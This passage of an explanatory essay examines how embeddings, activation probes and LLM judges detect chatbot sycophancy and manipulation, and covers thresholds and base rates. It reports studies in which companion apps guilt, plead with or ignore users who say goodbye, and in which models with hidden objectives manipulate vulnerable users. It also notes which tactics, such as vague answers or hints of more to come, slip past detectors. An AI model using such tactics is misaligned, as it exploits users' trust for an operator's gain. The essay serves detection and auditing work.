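$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

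where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. A lower value means that the model finds the text less surprising. The baseline compares the perplexity of the actual reply with that of a neutral reply to the same message. If the model finds "What a brilliant plan!" far more likely than a sober forecast, this is at least a hint that the user's enthusiasm has influenced it.

For a developer who runs the model, probes take even less computation than embeddings, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a small calculation. Keyword matching is sometimes good enough. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested each of 13 models on about 1.36 million combinations of persona and prompt, and used keyword matching to classify the replies as agreeing, partly agreeing or disagreeing. Its prompts ended with questions such as "Don't you agree?", which invite a plain yes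 or no. Keyword matching would be much less useful for long advice that accepts a doubtful premise without comment.

Each model has its own activation space, so researchers have to train a new probe direction for each new model, and Llama's results suggest that one model may need several. A single embedding direction can score replies from any chatbot, so researchers can use it to compare chatbots from different companies, although they would have to check that it works equally well on each chatbot's style.

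Reading activations has a clear advantage when the aim is to intervene early. Duszenko's probes were 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73–78% accurate by the end of the anchor sentence, and sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15% of the way into the reasoning. A developer could therefore stop or redirect a reply before the model finishes it. The benefits of steering the activations are less certain. On 50 scenarios, Bohacek and colleagues used an LLM judge to count how many of three signs of sycophancy each reply showed. The share was 0.43 with persona vectors and 0.33 with their own best method, but a written instruction to avoid sycophancy also achieved 0.33.

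A judge has an advantage over an embedding when the verdict depends on facts outside the reply, because it can consider the user's message and apply a definition to it. However, the judge may not know the facts either. Probes can miss signals in parts of the model that they don't read, and they can also flag a reply that is fine. For example, a model might lean towards the user's wrong answer partway through its reasoning and then correct itself. A developer may want to know about that, but the user received a good answer, and only a detector that reads the answer can confirm that.

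## Detecting manipulation: what the wording shows and what it leaves out

Some manipulative tactics are clear from a single reply. When a chatbot tells the would-be baker that she will have to live with what she did to her children, the wording explicitly appeals to guilt. Urgency ("You need to sign the lease today") and heavy flattery usually have typical wording too, which a direction built from matched pairs can measure.

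Suppose the chatbot writes, "Many new bakeries cover their costs within a few months, and a small loan would let you keep your savings." This is calm and could be true. It is manipulative if the chatbot has deliberately left out the bakeries that failed, or if its owner earns a commission on loans and has told it to sell them. To catch either problem, a detector would need information about what a fair answer includes or about the chatbot's owner. The reply's embedding can't supply that information because the reply doesn't contain it.

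Selective emphasis is a little easier to measure across many texts, where word choice may consistently favour one side, as FrameAxis assumes. In a single reply, the same emphasis might simply be appropriate to the question.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) lists 17 manipulative tactics. Eight appeal to emotion, for example through guilt, fear or flattery. The others rely on social pressure or on how the chatbot presents the options, for example by describing the expensive plan as the one most people choose. That sounds like ordinary advice, so a tone direction would be little help in detecting it.

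### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before saying goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each of six apps, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers coded the replies by hand, with almost perfect agreement.

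The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The study's overall figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31.2%.

The table lists the six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contained more than one tactic. De Freitas and colleagues did not embed the replies, so the last column is a guess based on how embeddings handle tone.

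| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Could a tone direction separate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | Partly, since friendly regret sounds similar |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | Probably |
| Pressing the user to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | Probably |
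| Hinting at something to gain by staying | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | Hardly |
| Restraining the user in words | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | Probably, but harmless role-play may look the same |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the conversation | 3.2% | No |

If these guesses are right, a tone direction has a good chance of detecting about half of the tactics recorded. It has no chance of detecting the last one from the reply alone, because asking what someone had for dinner is manipulative only if they have just said goodbye. Embedding the user's message with the reply would include the goodbye, but the direction might still not capture that the chatbot ignored it.

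Missing a hint at something more to come is worrying because such hints can keep people chatting after they say goodbye. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing sent 3.60, the most of any group, while those who received a needy plea to stay sent only 0.93. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, explained part of the effect.

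In another experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one exchange. They found the hint more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them more inclined to stop using the app or to warn others about it, as the pleas and the restraint did. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a polite, positive tone may hide the manipulation. A tone direction would therefore probably miss the tactic that kept people talking longest.

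These replies would make useful training data as long as both replies in each matched pair came from the same app. Otherwise, Flourish would supply 200 harmless replies and no manipulative ones, and the direction would partly measure the difference between a wellness coach and a fictional character.

### Embedding classifiers on a new topic

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested embedding classifiers and LLM judges on manipulative AI responses. They define "hidden intentions" as covert aims in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. Their ten categories are strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe code, covert advertising, political slant, selective personalisation (which includes flattery and constant agreement), emotional manipulation and disinformation.

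The examples with known labels came from two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, set up to show each behaviour on one topic and answer normally otherwise. For emotional manipulation, one version made vulnerable users feel guilty about food, and a second made them feel guilty about work. Each category had 400 prompts, split equally between the two versions, and half of the responses showed the behaviour.

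The researchers then used a separate language model, Mistral-Small-3 24B, to embed each question and answer together, and trained one classifier per category on these embeddings. The classifiers were very accurate on new responses from the first version. On manipulative responses from the second version, their F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell below 0.15 for several categories. The researchers attributed moderate scores in a few categories to stylistic quirks such as formulaic refusals. The classifiers also flagged many harmless answers that resembled the manipulative ones in vocabulary or style. For instance, an honest answer about what right-wing extremists think of immigration contains their vocabulary.

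Embeddings did poorly here, but the training data made that likely. In the first version, every manipulative answer was about the chosen topic, food, and the normal answers were about other things. This topic confound meant that a classifier could succeed just by recognising food. Embedding the question along with the answer made the topic even more prominent. The training data also included harmless answers from the second version but no manipulative ones, which made the classifiers more likely to label anything similar as harmless.

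The experiment therefore shows what happens when you train on manipulative replies about one subject. It doesn't show that embeddings contain no information about guilt. A fairer test would be to train on matched pairs from many subjects and then try a new subject.

Existing datasets from outside AI are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Shen and colleagues describe two well-known ones from 2024: MentalManip, which consists of film dialogue with about 13,000 annotations, and the SemEval task on persuasion techniques, which uses roughly 10,000 memes. Film dialogue and memes differ from a chatbot's advice in style, length and subject, so a classifier that does well on either dataset still needs a separate test on AI responses.

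### What LLM judges caught

Srivastav and colleagues tested LLM judges with two kinds of prompt, one describing the behaviour to look for and one about manipulation in general. The general prompt is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know what a chatbot might be doing. The table shows how many manipulative responses GPT-4.1 caught in five categories, and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

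| Category | Caught, with description | Wrongly flagged, with description | Caught, general prompt | Wrongly flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented consensus | 100% | 0% | 90.5% | 4.5% |
| Emotional manipulation | 84.1% | 10.1% | 89.9% | 11.5% |
| Selective personalisation | 80.0% | 0% | 83.5% | 33.5% |
| Covert advertising | 68.0% | 13.0% | 96.5% | 32.0% |
| Strategic vagueness | 77.1% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

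Invented consensus has stock phrases such as "most people think", and GPT-4.1 found nearly all of it. Vagueness was the hardest to notice without a description. GPT-4.1 missed over 95% of the vague answers, and two other judges, o3 and Mistral Medium 3, missed all of them. A vague answer uses phrases like "it depends", which a careful and honest adviser also uses. It is evasive because it lacks a recommendation, and an embedding would probably place it close to honest caution.

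Across all ten categories, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative responses when it was given a description and 20% when it wasn't. For o3, the figures were 22% and 52%. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% without a description but flagged 66% of the harmless responses. GPT-5.4, the most recent judge in the study, missed 27% with the general prompt, more than GPT-4.1, though other newer judges may do better. Giving GPT-5.4 all ten definitions at once reduced its misses to 18% but raised its false alarms from 10% to 21%.

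The test was also easier than real use in some respects. The manipulation was overt, each conversation had a single turn, and half of the responses were manipulative, probably a far higher share than in everyday conversations.

### Why concern and manipulation sound alike

The emotional manipulation category covers fear, guilt, urgency and artificial closeness. One of its sample phrases is "I worry about you", which a good friend might also say. An AI could write "I'm worried about you. Please eat something tonight" or "I'm worried about you. Please don't log off tonight." Both messages express concern and plead with the user, but the first asks for something that is good for her, while the second may serve only the company's interest in keeping her online.

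An embedding could tell these two sentences apart because one is about food and the other is about logging off, but this difference in topic would not help with a third sentence about money. As with honest bad news, the neutral examples should include sincere worry about the same subjects.

Even when given a description of emotional manipulation, the ten judges caught only 70–87% of it and wrongly flagged 8–12% of the harmless responses. Some of these errors may be in the labels, which recorded what the researchers had set the model up to do. Three annotators who checked a sample of 40 responses in this category agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their majority verdict contradicted the label in four cases. If one label in ten is wrong, GPT-4.1's accuracy of 87% is already close to the highest a good judge could reach.

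### Intent and context over several turns

*CogManip* tests manipulation over four turns instead of one. GPT-4o played users with particular vulnerabilities in 1,000 scenarios, and 13 models each played the assistant. An instruction that the user couldn't see set the assistant's main objective. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

This judge read the assistant's replies and its stated thoughts (text the model wrote, not its activations), since the thoughts might show a strategy that isn't apparent in the replies. A detector that embeds only the reply has no access to the thoughts or the objective.

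The strategies also appeared at different stages. Obfuscation and sycophantic answers were more common in the early turns, false authority and invented facts were more common in the middle, and emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependency came mostly towards the end. A detector that checks only the first reply would miss most of the emotional wording, while one that checks only the last might find the pressure but miss the false claim that led up to it. It would be better to use a tone direction to score every turn and look for a rise.

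Changing the hidden objective affected the wording of at least one model. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or steering the user to one option, its average score rose by 0.70 for dependency and 0.36 for emotional blackmail. An instruction to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered those scores by 1.41 and 1.03, but raised the scores for obfuscation and tactical deception. *CogManip* suggests that the model may have just become more cautious, so even a judge with access to the model's thoughts may have mistaken caution for manipulation.

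People also struggle to identify tactics from single replies. When two annotators labelled the tactics in 98 turns from Shen and colleagues' conversations, they chose the same label 55% of the time, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was higher, at 0.80, on how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden aim over a whole conversation, though they rated only 17 conversations.

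*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a more discouraging result for automatic detection. The researchers built a chat interface that warns users about manipulative tactics as they occur, and first tried to detect the tactics with an LLM classifier that read only the conversation. Two researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed moderately with each other (kappa between 0.352 and 0.486), but the classifier hardly agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106).

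The researchers then abandoned the classifier and took the labels from the chatbot's plans, since they had instructed it to choose a tactic before writing each reply. In an experiment with 488 people, warnings based on these plans reduced the shift in belief towards the chatbot's hidden aim by 78%. However, nobody outside the company would have access to such plans for a commercial chatbot.

### Whether manipulative wording changes beliefs

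*CogManip* also scored how well the simulated user resisted influence, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. This score correlated at −0.89 with the total manipulation score. Emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation of any single strategy, at −0.81, but each additional point of false authority was associated with a 0.126 drop in resistance, about twice the drop for emotional blackmail. Detecting false authority requires checking whether the claimed expertise exists, which a tone direction can't do.

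The correlations are probably too high. They come from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes much of the variation between conversations. The same judge scored both manipulation and resistance, so it may have given a dialogue a low resistance score because it had rated the dialogue as manipulative. The user was also a language model, which may not give in to the same tactics as a person.

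Shen and colleagues measured changes in belief among 1,035 people. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Participants then exchanged 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim, which was harmful in two of them and beneficial in the other two. Across all participants, ratings moved an average of 15.7 points up or down.

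The researchers then ran prompts from four earlier detection methods on the conversations, again with GPT-4o, and compared the results with the size of each person's change. Eight of the nine measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, including MentalManip's prompt for judging whether a conversation is manipulative (−0.02) and the prompt from the courtroom study *CLAIM* (0.04). The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. None of these methods used embeddings, but a tone score based on them would use even less information than a judge that reads the whole conversation.

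The prompts may still have found manipulation, because a guilt-laden message can leave a person's opinion unchanged. An honest explanation can also change someone's opinion a great deal. If the baker decides against the lease because a chatbot made her feel guilty, the decision may be sensible, but the reply was still manipulative. Wording is evidence of how a chatbot tried to influence someone, but measuring whether it succeeded requires information about the person.

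Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict the second rating directly from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. These results look much better, but part of the improvement may come from including the first rating, since somebody who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most models.

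GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, only slightly better than predicting that nobody would change their mind. That prediction would have been off by 15.7 points, the average size of the change. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than this baseline, with average errors of 15.9 and 16.6 points. Shen and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could embed the chatbot's messages and test whether scores for guilt or flattery improve on a prediction from the first rating alone.

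## From a score to a verdict: thresholds, rare cases and changed conditions

Anyone who wants to flag responses has to choose a threshold projection score above which to flag them. In the worked example, any threshold between −0.31 and 0.31 would separate the flattering answers from the neutral ones. In real data, the two groups' scores overlap, so any threshold will flag some neutral answers or miss some flattering ones.

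Choosing a threshold requires calibration data, which are responses that people have labelled and that were not used to build the direction. For each possible threshold, one uses these data to measure the true positive rate *t*, which is the share of manipulative responses that the threshold catches, and the false positive rate *f*, which is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the oncology study had to trade missed emergencies against false alarms.

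### When manipulation is rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on these two rates and on how common manipulation is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the results for 10,000 replies.

| | 1% manipulative | 20% manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 90 | 1,800 |
| Acceptable replies | 9,900 | 8,000 |
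| Wrongly flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 90 of 585 (15%) | 1,800 of 2,200 (82%) |

If π is the share of replies that are manipulative, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a test set where half the replies are manipulative, as in the study of hidden intentions, 95% of this detector's flags would be correct. In everyday use, if only 1% of replies were manipulative, most of its flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of labelling. If a detector flags none of *n* acceptable replies, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 acceptable replies with no false alarms.

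Prevalence also varies between companion apps. The same detector's flags would be correct 96% of the time on PolyBuzz, where 59% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative, but never on Flourish, where no replies were.

One can still estimate prevalence from unreliable flags if the two error rates are known. If *p* is the share of all replies that the detector flags, then

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

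In the first column of the table, *p* is 5.85%, which gives the correct prevalence of 1%. But a small, unnoticed rise in the false positive rate can double the estimate. If the rate rose to 6%, the detector would flag 6.84% of replies, and the formula would give a prevalence of 2.2% even though the true prevalence was still 1%.

### A threshold that flagged every correct answer

The clearest measured failure of an embedding threshold comes from research on hallucination. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, which answers a question from them. A response counts as hallucinated if the documents don't support it. One of the scores is the embedding distance between the response *r* and the closest retrieved document *d*:

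$$S(r) = 1 - \max_{d}\,\cos(r, d)$$

The main detector averages this score with two others. One uses an entailment model to find the sentence that the documents support least. The other is the share of content words with no similar word in the documents.

Sinha sets the threshold by conformal calibration, which starts from the share of hallucinations one is willing to miss. Suppose that share is 5% (a coverage target of 95%) and there are 599 labelled hallucinations. One sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the 30th as the threshold. A new hallucination from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 600 possible places in this order. Thirty of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is 30/600, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores. However, the guarantee covers only missed hallucinations, so a detector could satisfy it by flagging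 everything.

This is close to what happened with realistic errors:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Correct responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Synthetic: answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

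Coverage was near the target every time, as conformal calibration guarantees. With the synthetic errors, the average score was 0.493 for hallucinations and 0.110 for correct responses, and the two groups didn't overlap. With HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. Catching 95% of the hallucinations there meant lowering the threshold from 0.474 to 0.060, which flagged every correct response too.

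Lowering the coverage target to 80% on HaluEval, which accepts more missed hallucinations, hardly helped. The detector flagged 81% of the hallucinations and 90% of the correct responses, which is worse than flagging at random. Embedding distance alone also flagged every correct response at the 95% target, even with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large.

The figures for the other two realistic sets are less certain. The RAGTruth rate is based on 65 correct responses and has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contained hallucinations, which leaves about 19 correct ones. Because of this imbalance, the detector was 91.6% accurate on WikiBio even though it flagged half of the correct texts, and flagging every text would have been about 92% accurate.

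An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, caught 67% of the hallucinations in HaluEval and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct responses (11% according to an appendix). Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would have wrongly flagged about 78% of correct responses at the same catch rate. A method that compared the claims with the document could therefore detect most of the errors.

Similarity fails here because a realistic hallucination keeps the topic, vocabulary and structure of a correct answer. An answer that changes a five-year lease to a fifteen-year one still has an embedding close to the document's, while a swapped answer's embedding is far away because it is about something else. When Sinha examined 30 HaluEval cases by hand, 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. Sinha also argues that errors become harder to detect as developers train models to give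 more fluent and relevant answers. That may be true, but the datasets differ in task as well as model, so comparing them can't establish it.

The same argument applies to sycophantic agreement and selective emphasis, because both can closely resemble a good answer. It applies less well to flattery and guilt, which usually change the tone. Sinha also measured similarity to documents rather than position along a direction built from labelled examples, so the 100% rate isn't an estimate for a flattery direction.

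The gap between synthetic and real errors also matters when setting a flattery threshold. If the threshold is set using rewrites that call the user a genius in every paragraph, real replies with a single undeserved compliment would fall below it. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those replies might flag most friendly replies too.

### A new writing model or genre

Conformal calibration works only if new responses resemble the labelled ones. Any other way of choosing a threshold relies on the same assumption, though often less explicitly. Most measurements of what happens when conditions change come from research on writing style.

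*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how often each method could pick which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a text by a given author. In the easiest setting, one candidate was by the same author and the other was by a different author in a different genre. In the second, both candidates were in the same genre. In the third, a language model wrote both candidates in response to the same request, but saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing scores 50%.

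| Method | Different genres | Same genre | Two LLM answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance embeddings | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| BLEU, a measure of word overlap | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 15.7 | 26.3 | 41.8 |

The third setting is the most relevant to chatbots, because a flattering and a neutral answer to the same question also share a subject and a writer. This setting is difficult for every method, partly because the model may not have imitated the author well. Llama's scores are below chance because the prompt let it answer "both" or "none". With only two choices, it averaged 51%, which is about chance.

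The embedding scores also changed. On average, StyleDistance's cosine with the reference text was 0.19 higher for the right candidate than for the wrong one in the easiest setting, 0.05 higher in the second and 0.01 higher in the third. Suppose a match required a gap of at least 0.1. If the gaps follow a bell curve with the spread that Jangra and colleagues report, about three-quarters of the pairs would pass in the easiest setting, which used human writing, but only about 4% would pass in the third, which used the language model's writing.

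Combining inexpensive methods helped. In the third setting, a majority vote of three word-overlap measures and two style embeddings was right 68.2% of the time, about as often as GPT-4.1. A flattery detector might also benefit from combining its embedding score with a list of stock compliments.

Changing only the model that writes a text can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. Wang's survey describes a classifier based on short character sequences that identified who wrote French literary texts with 96.6% accuracy. On language models' imitations of the same writers, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. For imitations of Proust, it was 84.4% when Mistral wrote them and 49.0% when GPT did.

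The accuracy of LLM judges also depends on which model wrote the text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested an embedding method and an LLM judge, GPT-4o. Each was given 500 words by a person and two continuations, one by the same person and one by GPT-4o or Llama-70B, and had to choose the person's own. The embedding method used the style model by Wegmann and colleagues and chose the continuation closer to the original text. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, based on 100 texts in each genre.

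| Genre | Embeddings, GPT-4o text | Judge, GPT-4o text | Embeddings, Llama text | Judge, Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 100 | 33 | 100 | 50 |
| TV and film scripts | 95 | 68 | 88 | 91 |
| Blogs | 85 | 69 | 85 | 95 |
| News | 84 | 67 | 88 | 85 |
| Fiction | 70 | 96 | 67 | 100 |
| Academic | 55 | 73 | 55 | 87 |
| All genres | 82 | 68 | 81 | 85 |

The embeddings were about equally accurate whichever model wrote the text, but their accuracy varied by genre, from 55% on academic prose to 100% on podcast transcripts. The judge was much worse at recognising text from GPT-4o, and Abbas suggests this may be because it misclassified its own writing as human. On spoken text it usually chose the machine's version. These results don't show which method would detect flattery better, but they are a good reason to test any method separately on each genre and each chatbot.

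Embeddings can also beat a much larger model at a narrow task. *STEB* reports that, on a small test of finding other texts by the same author, the authorship model LUAR ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, and used less than 1/750 of the computation. However, LUAR had the advantage of being trained for that task, while an off-the-shelf embedding model has not been trained to detect flattery.

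### Longer replies and other languages

A reply's length affects whether its flattery crosses the threshold. Suppose a detector scores each sentence separately, giving 0.31 to a flattering sentence and −0.31 to a neutral one, and then averages the scores. A three-sentence reply with one flattering sentence scores about −0.10, and a ten-sentence reply with the same flattering sentence scores about −0.25. A threshold of −0.2 would flag the first and miss the second. If a new version of a chatbot gives longer answers, the detector could report less flattery even though users receive as many compliments as before.

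Very short texts contain little evidence. On a German test of whether two texts have the same author, Wang reports that F1 rose from about 0.78 for 25-word texts to nearly 1 for 900-word texts. A threshold set on long advice may therefore be unreliable for one-line replies.

Results can also depend on how the software handles long texts. Many embedding models accept only a limited number of tokens, so the software can either cut off the rest or split the text into pieces and average their embeddings. *STEB* compared these options on authorship tests in Dutch, Greek and Spanish. MSR, a multilingual style model, came first on truncated texts, while StyleDistance and the Wegmann model did best with averaged pieces. If a chatbot's flattery appears only in the final paragraph, cutting off the text could remove the evidence.

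An embedding model described as multilingual may not perform well in languages other than English. On *STEB*'s non-English tests, StyleDistance scored 58.4 out of 100, while its multilingual version scored 37.3. Someone who wants to score Polish replies needs labelled examples in Polish, because neither an English threshold nor the model's description shows what the error rates will be.

### A new embedding model

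Changing the embedding model makes the old direction and threshold unusable. Suppose a new model represents texts like the old one but with the two coordinates swapped, so that a text at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between any two texts stays the same if the new model embeds both, but the same text's score along the old direction (1, 0) rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and their vectors may have different numbers of entries.

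Search engines have the same difficulty when they change embedding models, because re-embedding millions of stored documents takes a lot of computation. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposed using a sample of texts embedded by both models to learn a conversion from the new model's space to the old one's. In searches of three text collections, this conversion recovered 95–99% of the results that re-embedding every document with the new model would have found.

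Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results in *When the Bill Falls*. They measured recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results. In one typical upgrade, from a MiniLM model to bge-base, the simplest conversion, a learned rotation, reached 46.8% of the new model's recall, and the best of five kinds of conversion reached 64%. Keeping the old model would have given 94.7%, so converting was much worse than not upgrading. The two studies used different collections, and Vejendla counted whatever the new model retrieved as correct, while Zhao and colleagues used judgements of which documents were relevant.

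Neither study converted a flattery threshold, and there is little reason to risk it, because a detector needs only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, which are easy to embed again. Choosing a new threshold then requires rebuilding the direction and recomputing the scores. Comparing new replies with old ones also requires embedding the old replies again, which is possible only if their text was kept, not just their vectors. If an outside company supplies the embeddings, regularly embedding the same few texts will reveal whether the company has changed its model.

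### Uses that can tolerate errors

Comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same prompts is one of the safer uses of a flattery score, partly because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. Suppose the new version scores 0.05 higher on average, and the differences between paired replies have a standard deviation of 0.4. In a single pair, a difference of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.013, so the increase is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

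Errors that affect only one version don't cancel out when the two versions are compared. If the new version writes shorter or chattier replies, its score could rise without any increase in flattery. Before drawing a conclusion, evaluators should compare reply lengths and read the pairs with the largest score differences. A model trained against such a score may also learn to lower it without changing the behaviour.

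The detector is also suitable for choosing which replies people should review. In the example with 1% prevalence, reviewers who read the 585 flagged replies would find 90 of the 100 manipulative ones. If they read 585 replies at random, they would find about six. Although 85% of the flags are wrong, this matters much less here because reviewers spend only a few minutes reading each mistakenly flagged reply. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies to find out what the detector misses.

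An LLM judge could do some of this reading. Sinha suggests using embeddings as a first filter and a judge as a second check, but did not test the combination. For a rough idea of its effect, suppose the judge had the same error rates as on HaluEval and made its mistakes independently of the embeddings. It would keep about 60 of the 90 correct flags and 35 of the 495 wrong ones, so 63% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two steps together would miss about 40 of the 100 manipulative replies. The mistakes may also not be independent, because both methods could wrongly flag a warm but honest reply.

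Automatic verdicts on single replies are harder to justify. If a system blocks every flagged reply, 495 users in the example lose an acceptable answer, and some of them may have been asking for comfort or a frank warning. It would be even less fair to penalise a company or publicly call its chatbot manipulative because one reply scored above a threshold. The company could reasonably ask which words were manipulative and what the user had said beforehand, and a projection score shows neither.
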